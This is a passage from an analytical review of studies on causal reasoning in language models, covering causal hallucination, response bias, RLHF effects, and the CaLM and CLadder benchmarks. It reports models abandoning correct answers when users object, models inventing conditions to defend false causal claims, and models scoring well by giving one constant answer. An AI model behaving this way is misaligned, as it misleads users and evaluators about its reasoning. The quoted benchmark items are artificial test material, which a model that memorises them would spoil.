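Most of the questions concern two events in one sentence. In one example, a woman returns with a gun minutes after a food company suspends her, kills two women and injures a co-worker. The model must decide whether "suspended" and "injuring" are causally related, and the correct answer is yes. These pairs come from three datasets: EventStoryLine (1,770 causal pairs), Causal-TimeBank (318) and MAVEN-ERE (57,992).

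Two other datasets, COPA and e-CARE, give short descriptions of events without surrounding text. COPA covers everyday life, while e-CARE also requires specialist knowledge, for example of biology. Both are multiple-choice tests. In one item, the model reads "The man fell unconscious" and chooses whether the cause was an assailant striking him on the head or taking his wallet. Gao and colleagues also turned each item into two yes-or-no questions, one for each option.

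None of these is an intervention question. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) classes event pairs as "semantic causality", meaning causal links that a text states or implies, and treats interventions and counterfactuals separately. Some labels also follow conventions that a model would be unlikely to guess. In one example, "quake" and "struck" do not count as causally related because the noun and its verb describe a single event. A model that labels them as causally related may have missed this convention rather than invented a cause.

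According to Gao and colleagues, OpenAI made text-davinci-003 by training text-davinci-002 further with RLHF, then made gpt-3.5-turbo by training text-davinci-003 on conversations. OpenAI did not disclose how it trained GPT-4. Gao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on only 1,000 items from each dataset. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on causal pairs, then on non-causal pairs.

| | EventStoryLine | Causal-TimeBank | MAVEN-ERE | e-CARE | COPA |
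|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 80.0 / 43.1 | 75.2 / 41.9 | 92.9 / 21.2 | 18.5 / 95.2 | 55.6 / 92.4 |
| text-davinci-003 | 74.4 / 67.7 | 64.4 / 71.9 | 75.1 / 53.6 | 41.0 / 86.4 | 80.4 / 82.3 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 80.2 / 54.4 | 82.6 / 55.0 | 85.8 / 28.5 | 75.5 / 66.9 | 96.3 / 43.2 |
| GPT-4 | 94.7 / 41.4 | 97.4 / 39.1 | 92.4 / 33.9 | 84.8 / 57.5 | 97.9 / 38.5 |

On EventStoryLine, GPT-4 recognised nearly all the causal pairs but also labelled 58.6% of the non-causal pairs as causal, so its overall accuracy was 51.4%. A model that always answered no would have scored about 82%, because fewer than one pair in five is causal. Gao and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Base, a much smaller model, on the dataset, and it scored 79.8%. They concluded from such comparisons that ChatGPT is not a good causal reasoner.

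This comparison mixes discrimination with response bias. Gao and colleagues note that RoBERTa had learned from its training data how rare causal pairs are. GPT-4 did not have this information. Gao and colleagues did not calculate d′, but the accuracies they report imply a d′ of 1.30 for RoBERTa and 1.40 for GPT-4, so the two models separated causal from non-causal pairs about equally well. On MAVEN-ERE, though, RoBERTa separated them much better, with a d′ of 1.86 against 1.02 for GPT-4.

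### Discrimination and bias across the four models

The table below applies the same arithmetic to all the published accuracies. Each cell shows d′, with the criterion c in brackets. A negative c means a tendency to say yes.

| | EventStoryLine | Causal-TimeBank | MAVEN-ERE | e-CARE | COPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 0.67 (−0.51) | 0.48 (−0.44) | 0.67 (−1.13) | 0.77 (1.28) | 1.57 (0.65) |
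| text-davinci-003 | 1.12 (−0.10) | 0.95 (0.11) | 0.77 (−0.29) | 0.87 (0.66) | 1.78 (0.04) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.96 (−0.37) | 1.06 (−0.41) | 0.50 (−0.82) | 1.13 (−0.13) | 1.62 (−0.98) |
| GPT-4 | 1.40 (−0.92) | 1.67 (−1.11) | 1.02 (−0.92) | 1.22 (−0.42) | 1.74 (−1.16) |

Gao and colleagues write that successive upgrades made the models increasingly inclined to see causal relationships, whether or not they exist. On e-CARE, the criterion did fall across the series, from 1.28 to −0.42, and the later models asserted more false causes. But d′ rose from 0.77 to 1.22 over the same upgrades, so the later models were also better at telling true causes from false ones.

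Some of GPT-4's values depend on very few answers. Its Causal-TimeBank figures imply that the sample contained about 39 causal pairs and that GPT-4 missed one of them. If it had missed two, d′ would have been 1.36 instead of 1.67.

### The step that added RLHF

Gao and colleagues suggest that the models' growing tendency to answer yes may be an "alignment tax" of RLHF, a loss of ability that comes with training on human preferences. They cite the upgrades from text-davinci-003 to gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, but by their own account OpenAI had added RLHF one step earlier, between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

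At that step, accuracy on EventStoryLine's non-causal pairs rose from 43.1% to 67.7%, while accuracy on causal pairs fell only from 80.0% to 74.4%. Causal hallucination became less common on all three event datasets. On e-CARE and COPA, where text-davinci-002 had answered no too often, text-davinci-003 answered yes more often. So the criterion moved towards zero on all five datasets. The consistent shift towards yes came later, with gpt-3.5-turbo.

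Discrimination improved too, by about 0.45 on EventStoryLine and 0.47 on Causal-TimeBank. The gains on the other three datasets were between 0.1 and 0.2, small enough that they could be an artefact of the change in criterion. On the multiple-choice versions of e-CARE and COPA, where a tendency to say yes cannot affect the choice between two options, accuracy fell slightly at this step, from 78.4% to 76.7% and from 94.4% to 93.2% respectively. Any real improvement was therefore probably limited to events in sentences.

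Even on EventStoryLine, part of text-davinci-003's advantage may come from elicitation, since text-davinci-002 seems to have been capable of some of the same improvement when the prompt made the task clearer. Gao and colleagues also tested both models with three to six worked examples in the prompt. The examples raised text-davinci-002's d′ from 0.67 to between 0.83 and 0.91 without any retraining, while text-davinci-003 scored between 1.06 and 1.24. The average gap between the models shrank from 0.45 to about 0.27.

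It's also doubtful that comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 isolates the effect of preference training. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI had already trained text-davinci-002 on answers that people wrote and on model answers that labelers rated 7 out of 7. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives the same account. Human judgements therefore shaped both models, and text-davinci-003 added a reward model and reinforcement learning. OpenAI did not publish the data for either model, so other differences between them could also have affected the results.

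If RLHF did cause the gain, it did not improve performance on language tasks in general. Ye and colleagues tested the same models on 21 datasets covering nine tasks, such as reading comprehension and sentiment classification. They found text-davinci-003 comparable to text-davinci-002 on most tasks and worse on two. They also suggest that gpt-3.5-turbo may be a smaller model than its predecessor, so something other than the conversational data may have shifted its criterion.

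On EventStoryLine, changing the prompt can move the criterion further than any of this training did. When Gao and colleagues added the words "one-step" to the question, to discourage text-davinci-003 from accepting remote connections, accuracy rose from 67.7% to 91.7% on non-causal pairs and fell from 74.4% to 44.4% on causal pairs. The criterion moved by 0.86 towards no, while d′ rose only from 1.12 to 1.24. Adding two causal and four non-causal examples to the prompt instead moved the criterion by 1.43 towards yes. Gao and colleagues rightly say that the "one-step" prompt doesn't truly improve causal reasoning. By the same standard, a stronger tendency to say yes after an upgrade doesn't show that causal reasoning got worse.

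One prompt did leave text-davinci-003 almost unable to tell causal pairs from non-causal ones. When Gao and colleagues rephrased the question in terms of Pearl's counterfactual view of causation, the model accepted 99.2% of the non-causal pairs as causal. They attribute this to inaccurate counterfactual reasoning.

### Plausible explanations

The models were much better at explaining causal links than at detecting them. Gao and colleagues asked text-davinci-003, gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to explain true causal pairs from e-CARE, and checked 100 explanations from each model by hand. They judged 82% to 85% acceptable, compared with 89.5% of explanations written by people.

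Models can also argue fluently for a false claim. In one news story, a man who had lost his job walked into his former office with a shotgun, shot three people and fled. Asked whether "fleeing" and "walked" were causally related, a model answered that they were, because people flee from intimidating situations and walking into the office was such a situation. Gao and colleagues sorted 100 errors per model and found that the most common kind was inventing a condition not supported by the text, which made up 31% of the errors for text-davinci-003, 39% for gpt-3.5-turbo and 45% for GPT-4. They suspect that training on dialogue encourages long answers that stray from the text.

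An evaluator who doesn't reread the story could accept such an explanation, so these errors are the kind the suppression account predicts. But neither analysis includes text-davinci-002, so it is unclear whether invented conditions were less common before RLHF.

### FLAN-T5 before and after RLHF

Because OpenAI had not released its training data, Gao and colleagues instead compared FLAN-T5-Large, an open model already fine-tuned on instructions, with a version trained with RLHF on Anthropic's public preference dataset. The accuracies are again given for causal pairs first, then non-causal pairs, and the d′ values are calculated from them.

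| | Before RLHF | After RLHF | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EventStoryLine | 91.1 / 18.6 | 97.9 / 1.5 | 0.45 | −0.14 |
| Causal-TimeBank | 82.6 / 23.0 | 99.0 / 0.9 | 0.20 | −0.04 |
| MAVEN-ERE | 93.5 / 12.8 | 99.4 / 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

After RLHF, the model answered yes to almost every question. On EventStoryLine it accepted 97.9% of the causal pairs and 98.5% of the non-causal ones, so its answers no longer helped distinguish the two. The difference between these rates amounts to about ten answers across the 1,770 causal pairs, which is too small to treat the negative d′ as a reversal.

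The bias clearly shifted, but the loss of discrimination is less certain. If the model's evidence is more spread out for causal pairs than for non-causal ones, a change in the criterion alone can produce the whole fall in d′. The spread for causal pairs would have to be about 1.2 times that for non-causal pairs on Causal-TimeBank, 1.3 times on MAVEN-ERE and 1.9 times on EventStoryLine, and at least the two smaller ratios are plausible. RLHF may therefore have left the model able to distinguish the pairs but made it answer "yes" so often that its answers no longer showed this ability. Comparing the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" for individual pairs could settle this.

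Gao and colleagues offer a possible explanation based on the preference data. Only 10.29% of the questions containing "why" also contain "not", so most of the data would teach the model about causes rather than their absence. In the preferred answers, "yes" also appears about twice as often as "no". They did not test this explanation, which they could have done by training on a balanced version of the data.

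There are reasons to doubt both parts. A question such as "Why did the medicine not work?" still asks for a cause, so the word "not" is weak evidence that an example teaches non-causality. Gao and colleagues report the count of "yes" and "no" only for the preferred answers. If "yes" is also twice as frequent as "no" among the rejected answers, its frequency would not train the reward model to favour it.

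A failure this uniform could also have little to do with causation, since the trained model might say yes to any short yes-or-no question. Testing it on non-causal questions would have shown whether it does. The comparison covers one small model and one dataset, and the appendix does not describe the reward model or the penalty for drift. A badly tuned training run could have damaged the model in ways that RLHF normally doesn't.

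Still, the result counts against a general claim that preference training improves causal judgement. It also doesn't fit well with the suppression account, which predicts fewer noticeable errors, because a model that labels nearly every pair of events as causal makes very noticeable ones. The Anthropic data consist of conversations with an assistant, not judgements about event pairs, so the evaluators probably never had a chance to penalise this error.

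Before RLHF, FLAN-T5 already accepted 81.4% of EventStoryLine's non-causal pairs as causal, so RLHF did not create the tendency. It may come from pretraining, which is Gao and colleagues' other explanation, because people often write that one event led to another but rarely that two events are unrelated.

### Later work on causal hallucination

Studies from 2025 and 2026 show how far the problem persists in newer models. The ones below do not compare a model before and after preference training, so they do not establish what role that training plays.

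In *Zero-Shot Event Causality Identification via Multi-source Evidence Fuzzy Aggregation*, Zeng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested several newer models on Causal-TimeBank. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, found 76.0% of the causal links, and 28.2% of the pairs it labeled causal were causal. For GPT-4 in 2023, the figures were 97.4% and 6.1%. If causal pairs were as rare in the new samples as in the full dataset, DeepSeek-R1 mislabeled roughly 8% of the non-causal pairs as causal, compared with GPT-4's 61%. However, the prompts differed. Zeng and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and counted a link only when the two answers agreed, which by itself removes some false alarms.

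Small models still label most event pairs as causal, including pairs that are not. Zhao and Yan (2026), in *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination*, measure this bias as accuracy on causal pairs minus accuracy on non-causal pairs. On EventStoryLine, the difference was 84 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 76 for Llama3.2-1B. After they fine-tuned both models on worked explanations that reach the correct answer, the differences fell to 6 and 9 points.

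A coin toss would score zero on this measure, so a low value alone does not show good judgement. Zhao and Yan also report mean accuracy, and the two numbers together determine d′. On EventStoryLine, d′ rose from 0.40 to 0.83 for the Qwen model but only from 0.60 to 0.69 for the Llama model, whose gain there was mostly a change in bias. The Llama model's d′ rose more, by about 0.6 and 0.9, on the two datasets not used for training. Zhao and Yan trained the models by imitation, not on preferences, but their experiment shows that further training can reduce causal hallucination and improve discrimination at the same time. Training on yes-or-no labels without explanations helped far less.

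Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, tested larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on a harder distinction. They asked 12 instruction-tuned models whether one variable directly causes another and compared the answers with published causal graphs. For example, exposure to a virus causes a positive test only indirectly, through infection. The models wrongly accepted 40.0% of such indirect links as direct. They also accepted 36.0% of reversed links and 28.2% of the remaining false ones. In more than 80% of the errors on indirect and reversed links, the model stated a confidence of at least 80%.

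Errors were thus most frequent where false claims look most like true ones. This pattern could arise because training removed only the obvious errors, or because related variables are harder for anyone to judge. Researchers would need to test the corresponding base models to find out whether the gap between the rates of obvious and subtle errors widened during training.

When a test uses event pairs or variable names, a model can draw on what it has read. In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) instead gave models the evidence to judge. They adapted a task that psychologists use to study illusions of causality, in which people see a causal connection that the evidence doesn't support. Each of 1,000 scenarios listed 20 to 100 patients, some treated and some untreated, with the same recovery rate in both groups. The models rated the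 treatment's effectiveness from 0 (ineffective) to 100 (totally effective). The average rating was 75.7 for GPT-4o-Mini, 40.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33.1 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o-Mini never answered 0, and Gemini did so in 20.5% of cases.

These ratings are hard to interpret as a failure to tell effective treatments from useless ones, because no scenario contained a treatment that worked. A model that rates every treatment 50 would give the same answers here as one that rates useless treatments 50 and effective ones 95. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid the ends of a scale and recommend adding scenarios with real differences. Zero isn't strictly the right answer either, because a drug can help even when treated patients recover no more often than untreated ones, as in the hospital example. The scale had no option for saying that the records were insufficient to judge.

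Models can also give that reply too often. Zhao, Yan and Hu describe "causal neglect" in Qwen models, which often answer that there is too little information to infer a causal relationship even when the text provides enough. They suggest that instruction tuning or other training after pretraining may make the models more conservative, but this is a conjecture, as is Gao and colleagues' explanation of the opposite error. Not every Qwen model shows causal neglect, because Qwen2.5-1.5B accepted 89% of EventStoryLine's non-causal pairs as causal before Zhao and Yan retrained it.

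## Comparisons across many models: what CaLM and CLadder show about chat training

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Evaluation of Language Models*, tested 28 models on a benchmark called CaLM and listed the training stages each model had gone through. The strongest model tested was GPT-4, so the scores don't show what today's models can do. But models with and without RLHF answered the same questions, and Chen and colleagues drew conclusions about RLHF from the results.

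CaLM contains 126,334 questions in 46 tasks, each in English and Chinese. The tasks fall into 21 scenarios, such as calculating an average treatment effect. Each scenario belongs to one of Pearl's three levels or to a fourth, causal discovery, where the model must decide whether one thing causes another and in which direction. Each model answered under nine kinds of prompt, including the question alone, the question with one or three solved examples, and the question with examples that included worked reasoning.

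Ten of the models had only pretraining, eight also had SFT, and ten had both SFT and RLHF. The models with RLHF had the highest average accuracy in 18 of the 21 scenarios. Those with SFT alone beat those with only pretraining in 13 scenarios, not far from the 10 or 11 expected by chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that RLHF can modestly improve causal reasoning, and that SFT on data unrelated to causality makes little difference.

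### Which models had RLHF

The three groups differ in much more than their training stages. Four of the ten models with only pretraining are GPT-3 models from 2020, the smallest of which has 0.35 billion parameters. The RLHF models all date from late 2022 or later and include GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2. A newer model from a richer developer would probably do better on causal questions even if RLHF contributed nothing.

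Excluding the 13 models available only through their developers' interfaces removes much of this imbalance. The last column below averages the accuracies Chen and colleagues report for the 15 models with downloadable weights.

| Training | Closed models | Open models | Average accuracy of the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 4 (GPT-3 series) | 6 | 30.4% |
| SFT | 5 (text-ada-001 to text-davinci-002) | 3 | 29.0% |
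| SFT and RLHF | 4 (text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 2) | 6 | 30.8% |

Among the open models, the advantage of RLHF shrinks to 0.4 points. These groups aren't matched either, and individual results vary widely. Baichuan1-chat, a 13-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF, averaged 21.7%. A base model about half its size from the same company averaged 30.8%, and even the smallest GPT-3 model averaged 22.9%.

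Chen and colleagues also suggest that RLHF may help with the harder levels, interventions and counterfactuals, because GPT-3.5-Turbo did better than text-davinci-003 on these but worse on discovery and association. However, their own list of models marks both as having had SFT and RLHF, so the reversal must come from another difference, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo's further training on conversations or how OpenAI applied RLHF to each model.

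The upgrade from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, which added RLHF, is a better comparison. Accuracy on CaLM's correlation questions rose from 54.3% to 54.7%. On event pairs in sentences, the task that Gao and colleagues studied, text-davinci-003 scored 61.1% and its predecessor no more than 58.4%. Neither gain suggests a large effect, and text-davinci-002's training had already used human ratings.

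### Llama 2 with and without chat training

CaLM includes one pair of models with the same size and pretraining, Meta's Llama 2 70B and its chat version. The chat version was trained with both SFT and RLHF, so the pair shows their combined effect. The table gives both models' results overall and on one scenario from each of three levels.

| | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 70B chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, all scenarios and prompts | 28.1% | 28.6% |
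| Scenario and prompt combinations above random guessing | 79 of 189 | 88 of 189 |
| Accuracy with three solved examples | 48.8% | 41.3% |
| Accuracy with one solved example | 39.1% | 37.2% |
| Discovery: cause and effect between two events | 52.9% | 59.2% |
| Intervention: average treatment effect, with worked reasoning in the prompt | 89.4% | at most 71.9% |
| Counterfactual: "counterfactual reasoning" scenario | 38.0% | 40.8% |

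The chat model's three best results across all combinations of scenario and prompt were on discovery. The third-best was 71.9%, so the model scored no higher than that outside discovery.

Chat training barely changed average accuracy because gains on some prompts offset losses on others. With three solved examples in the prompt, the base model scored 7.5 points higher than the chat model. Excluding the prompts with one or three solved examples, the chat model averaged about 26% across the remaining seven, and the base model about 24%. On treatment effects, a type of intervention question, the base model could follow a worked calculation that the chat model followed less well or not at all.

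This pattern fits the idea that chat training elicits existing ability better than the idea that it improves reasoning. The chat model needs less help to show what it can do, but it does worse when the prompt supplies that help. But the evidence is limited to one pair of models from 2023, and a solved example can raise a score without any reasoning, as some of the results below suggest.

### Blank answers and constant answers

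One CaLM scenario, causal effect identification, gives a causal graph with unobserved confounders and asks whether the effect of one variable on another can be determined from it. The answer is yes or no, so guessing would score about 50%. Llama 2 70B came last of the 28 models. Chen and colleagues found that it left many answers blank, both with the question alone and with worked reasoning in the prompt, and that this lowered its ranking on all the symbolic tasks. Because a blank earns no credit, a model that can solve these problems but gives no answer scores lower than one that guesses.

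Chat training did not solve the problem, since the chat version still ranked 27th. But its accuracy on this scenario was 23 points higher in Chinese than in English, which would be odd if the difficulty were in the causal reasoning. Chen and colleagues report that Llama-based models, when given only the question, usually gave short, usable replies in Chinese and less effective ones in English. Vicuna, another Llama-based model, ranked 25th on the scenario, but with one solved example it had the fourth-best result of all 252 combinations of model and prompt.

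Formatting probably explains some very low scores on treatment effects too. These questions require a probability to four decimal places in a fixed computer-readable format. Llama 2 13B scored 87.4% with the prompt that included worked reasoning but averaged 19.4% over all nine prompts, which implies about 11% on the other eight. The prompts illustrated the format with the dummy value 0.1234, and in some tasks several models, including GPT-4, answered 0.1234 to every question.

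A model can also score well by giving the same answer to every question. A natural indirect effect, a counterfactual quantity, is the part of a treatment's effect that passes through an intermediate variable. On questions about these effects, Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Koala 13B all scored 73.3% when given three solved examples, and two Baichuan models scored 73.2%. Koala and Llama 2 13B had the top result among all 252 combinations of model and prompt, ahead of GPT-4 with any prompt. Most likely, all five models gave the same answer to nearly every question, and that answer was correct 73% of the time. Chen and colleagues report that 26 of the 28 models gave the same answer to every question in at least one task.

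If chat training teaches a model to reply in the requested form, its accuracy will rise even though its causal reasoning has not changed. This most basic kind of elicitation could account for some of the RLHF group's lead. Checking this would require counting blank and unreadable answers separately from wrong ones, and reporting accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is yes and those whose correct answer is no.

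### Changing an answer after an objection

Chen and colleagues also tested whether models keep their answers when challenged. After the first reply, they sent one of two adversarial follow-ups, called "doubt" and "ignore", and recorded whether the answer changed. Models with RLHF changed their answers more often than models without it. They therefore say that RLHF makes a model both more responsive to people and easier to talk out of a correct answer.

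CaLM also found that its 28 models as a whole changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, so this imbalance is not specific to RLHF. Averaged over scenarios, six models turned more than 15% of their correct answers into wrong ones. No model corrected as many as 20% of its errors, and only Claude 2 corrected more than 15%, after the "doubt" message.

Part of the imbalance may be arithmetic, because any change to a correct answer makes it wrong, whereas a wrong answer to a multiple-choice or numerical question can change into a different wrong answer. A model that picked an answer at random after each objection would show the same imbalance on any question with more than two possible answers. Blank replies probably add to it, because the follow-ups produced more of them, especially from Llama-based models.

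Robustness, the consistency of a model's answers under the two follow-ups, was 72.7% for the Llama 2 base model and 47.8% for the chat version. But the base model's robustness was highest, between 97% and 100%, on three scenarios where it ranked 25th or 26th of 28 models for accuracy. Answers that are blank or always the same are very stable, so some of the robustness lost in chat training may have reflected unresponsiveness rather than well-founded confidence.

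The effect is also inconsistent across developers. Excluding the Llama 2 pair, open models with RLHF had an average robustness of 70.6%, and those with only pretraining had 70.7%. Vicuna, which had no RLHF, abandoned correct answers most often. Its developers fine-tuned it on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, so it may have learned to do this by imitating a model that did have RLHF. CausalT5k, covered in a later section, directly tests how models respond when a user disagrees about a causal claim.

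### How CLadder generates its questions

Many of CaLM's weaknesses come from mixing tasks, formats and languages. CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, is more uniform, and all its answers are yes or no. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes how a program writes the questions. It starts with a causal graph and a query at one of Pearl's three levels, uses an inference engine to compute the correct answer, and then translates the symbols into English. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) reports that the variables are binary, the graphs cover arrangements such as confounding and mediation, and the wording comes from fixed templates.

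The question states the graph and the probabilities, so a model can in principle answer it without knowing anything about the subject. To separate reasoning from knowledge, Jin and colleagues also produced versions with causal links that contradict common sense and versions with nonsense words in place of the nouns. A model that relies on what it has read about smoking and lungs should do worse on both.

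Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, used the program to generate 9,866 new questions and tested models from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5.6. The table below combines their results for ten question types by level, using CaLM's classification, which differs slightly from theirs. The last row, discussed below, is not a language model.

| | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual | All |
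|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 47.6% | 68.5% | 56.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 | 66.3% | 86.8% | 68.8% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.2% | 83.5% | 70.7% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 85.6% | 78.1% | 81.4% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 97.1% | 98.0% | 91.2% | 94.7% |
| Random forest | 92.1% | 96.1% | 79.1% | 86.8% |

Newer models do much better, but each is a chat model that differs from its predecessor in size, data and training, so the trend isn't evidence about the effect of preference training. In one comparison that holds the model fixed, letting GPT-5.5 reason before it answers raises its accuracy by 13 points, more than the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 without reasoning.

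The intervention questions are easier than the association questions for every model in the table. Most of them ask about an average treatment effect, and GPT-4 got 98.5% of those right. Clarke and colleagues found that these questions are easy because many of them give the probability of the outcome without the treatment and then with it, and ask whether the treatment raises that probability. Comparing the first two numbers nearly always gives the right answer, even when the question lists as many as seven, so these questions can't show whether a model adjusts for confounders. In the hospital example, comparing the overall recovery rates in the same way would make a helpful drug look harmful.

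### How much of a high score is causal reasoning?

Clarke and colleagues argue that shortcuts of this kind may explain most of the success on CLadder. They trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on superficial features of the questions. These included the number of characters, the first, second and last probability, and whether words such as "increase" or "overall" appeared. The forest has no representation of a causal graph, yet it scored 86.8%, higher than GPT-5.5 without reasoning.

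They also showed that language models can learn the patterns quickly. Four small and medium-sized chat models scored between 52% and 64% before fine-tuning. All four exceeded 80% after fine-tuning on 2,000 CLadder questions with answers, and 94% after 16,000. CLadder has been public since 2023 and widely copied, so newer models may well have seen it in training. If they have, anyone comparing an old base model with a new chat model would wrongly attribute gains from that exposure to chat training.

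In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues deleted information from the questions. Deleting the causal graph and the background conditions lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they deleted one or all of the probabilities, which made the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. A much smaller edit had a larger effect on one question that GPT-5.2 had always answered correctly. When they removed "hard" from "hard-working", the model answered wrong in almost all of 100 attempts.

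The deletions show that CLadder's questions often don't require the information they contain. They are weaker evidence about what a model does when that information is present. A good statistician who had to answer yes or no without seeing the graph would also compare the rates, and without any numbers would rely on knowledge of the subject. With this test set's ordinary stories, both guesses would often be right. The "hard-working" result is stronger evidence that the model had not worked out the answer, because a model that had would not depend on that word. However, this result is for GPT-5.2, and Clarke and colleagues do not report the same test with reasoning switched on.

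Their detailed results are also evidence against the shortcut explanation, at least for the models that reason. On questions about deterministic counterfactuals, in which fixed rules decide what would have happened, the random forest scored 48.6%, no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.0%. The patterns that Clarke and colleagues identified can't account for GPT-5.5's score, though a larger model might have found other patterns that the forest's features miss.

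Collider-bias questions provide similar evidence. They concern two variables that are unrelated in general but become correlated among cases selected for a common effect. In CLadder, the correct answer depends only on whether the question asks if one variable affects the other or if it does not. The forest got all of these questions right. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 got 58.6% right, GPT-5.6 Sol got 69.7% and GPT-5.5 got 94.5%. This pattern should have been one of the easiest to use for models that had absorbed CLadder's patterns in training, but two of the three largely missed it.

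Recognising the story can also be enough to answer questions in CLadder's "easy" set, because each everyday story tends to have its effects in a consistent direction. The "hard" set reverses those directions. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.2% on the easy set, 94.5% on the hard set, 94.1% on the version without commonsense content and 95.2% on the version that contradicts common sense. It was therefore not relying on familiar stories, but it could still have been relying on the templates, which all the versions share.

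### A second benchmark at chance level

Clarke and colleagues ran models on CounterBench, a 2026 set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names, to see whether success on CLadder carries over to other tests. Every commercial model, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with and without reasoning, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where guessing would give 50%. The random forest scored 79.1%, and the models fine-tuned on CLadder scored between 59.2% and 71.5%.

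Clarke and colleagues take this as evidence that the commercial models' success on CLadder doesn't generalise. But GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-5.6 Sol differ enormously on CLadder, including on its counterfactuals, and it would be surprising if several years of progress had made no difference on similar questions. The prompt asked for a one-word answer, and a model that always said no would also score about 50% on a balanced test. Like the blank answers in CaLM, the scores could reflect how the models responded to the prompt or read the questions, as well as an inability to reason about them. Separate accuracies for the yes and no questions would help distinguish these explanations, but Clarke and colleagues report only the totals.

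Clarke and colleagues cite *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, a 2025 study by Du and colleagues that tested models on statistical pitfalls such as survivorship bias, using more realistic material than CLadder's. The models' conclusions changed depending on how the variables were labeled. So a model that does equally well on CLadder's invented and counterintuitive stories may still be swayed by variable names when it has to notice the statistical problem itself.

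### Causal benchmarks on successive training stages

Comparing the 28 models in CaLM, or the GPT series on CLadder, cannot isolate the effect of preference training because the models differ in too many other ways. Comparing saved versions of one model after each training stage would avoid this problem. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) does this with OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model, using the same 76 tasks after SFT, after DPO and at 14 points during and after RLVR. However, the tasks concern instrumental convergence (the tendency of different goals to lead to the same intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources) rather than causal reasoning. A search in October 2026 found no causal benchmark results for successive stages of OLMo or of Tülu 3, another open model family.

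The nearest substitute is *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026), which tests a 14-billion-parameter model on CLadder, CaLM and two other benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning. It reports that the gains generalise, but the model had already learned to reason at length, and the study covers training on causal problems, not general preference training.

Clarke and colleagues ran CLadder on the final instruction-tuned version of OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters. It scored 55.3% overall, which is near chance, but 88.3% on questions about average treatment effects and only 24.0% on questions about "explaining away". In the latter, an event has two independent causes, and once it has happened, learning that one cause was present makes the other less likely. If the correct answers are split evenly between yes and no, a score of 24% means that the model can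 tell the cases apart but usually gives the wrong answer. SFT or DPO could produce or remove such an error without changing what the model can distinguish. If most of the correct answers are the same, response bias alone could explain the score.

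## Training directly on causal questions: preference pairs compared with checked answers

Training a single model on causal questions and testing it before and after avoids the differences between released models. In *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback*, Hüyük, Xu and colleagues (2024) did this with DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Theirs is the closest test so far of whether preference training can improve causal reasoning. Two studies from 2025 did something similar with RLVR, which rewards answers that a program has checked and found correct.

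In the DPO experiment, Hüyük and colleagues marked one answer as better than another when its conclusion was correct and the other's was wrong, without using human preferences.

### Pairing factual and counterfactual questions

In their simplest task, a party host hands out candy. Anna is happy if she gets at least 4 pieces, and Bill if he gets at least 6. Dave is happy if Anna and Bill are both happy, or if he gets at least 10 pieces. The number of pieces each person gets varies at random between 1 and 12. The factual question gives these numbers and asks whether Dave is happy. The counterfactual question then reverses whether Anna is happy, for example by supposing that she is unhappy regardless of the candy, and asks about Dave again.

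Suppose Anna gets 5 pieces, Bill 7 and Dave 2. Dave is happy, but he wouldn't be if Anna were unhappy, so her happiness is necessary for his. If Dave had received 11 pieces, he would be happy whether or not Anna was. To tell these cases apart, a model has to answer correctly both whether Dave is happy and whether he would be if Anna were unhappy.

Hüyük and colleagues therefore measure both errors and inconsistency. The error rate is the share of wrong answers, averaged over factual and counterfactual questions. An inconsistency rate is the share of cases in which a model's factual and counterfactual answers together imply the wrong conclusion. For the necessity rate, the possible conclusions are that the cause was necessary for the outcome, that it was not necessary, or that the issue doesn't arise because the cause or the outcome was absent. A second rate covers sufficiency, meaning whether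 the cause would have produced the outcome in cases where both were absent. Two more rates cover cases with only the cause or only the outcome.

The average of the four rates reduces to a simple formula:

$$\text{average inconsistency} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,\big[\,2\,P(\text{factual answer wrong}) + P(\text{only the counterfactual answer wrong})\,\big]$$

Suppose a model gets 20% of factual questions and 20% of counterfactual questions wrong. If the errors always fall in the same cases, the average inconsistency rate is 10%. If they never overlap, it is 15%, because more cases then contain at least one wrong answer. In the formula, a factual error also has twice the weight of a counterfactual error that occurs alone.

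### Building the preference pairs

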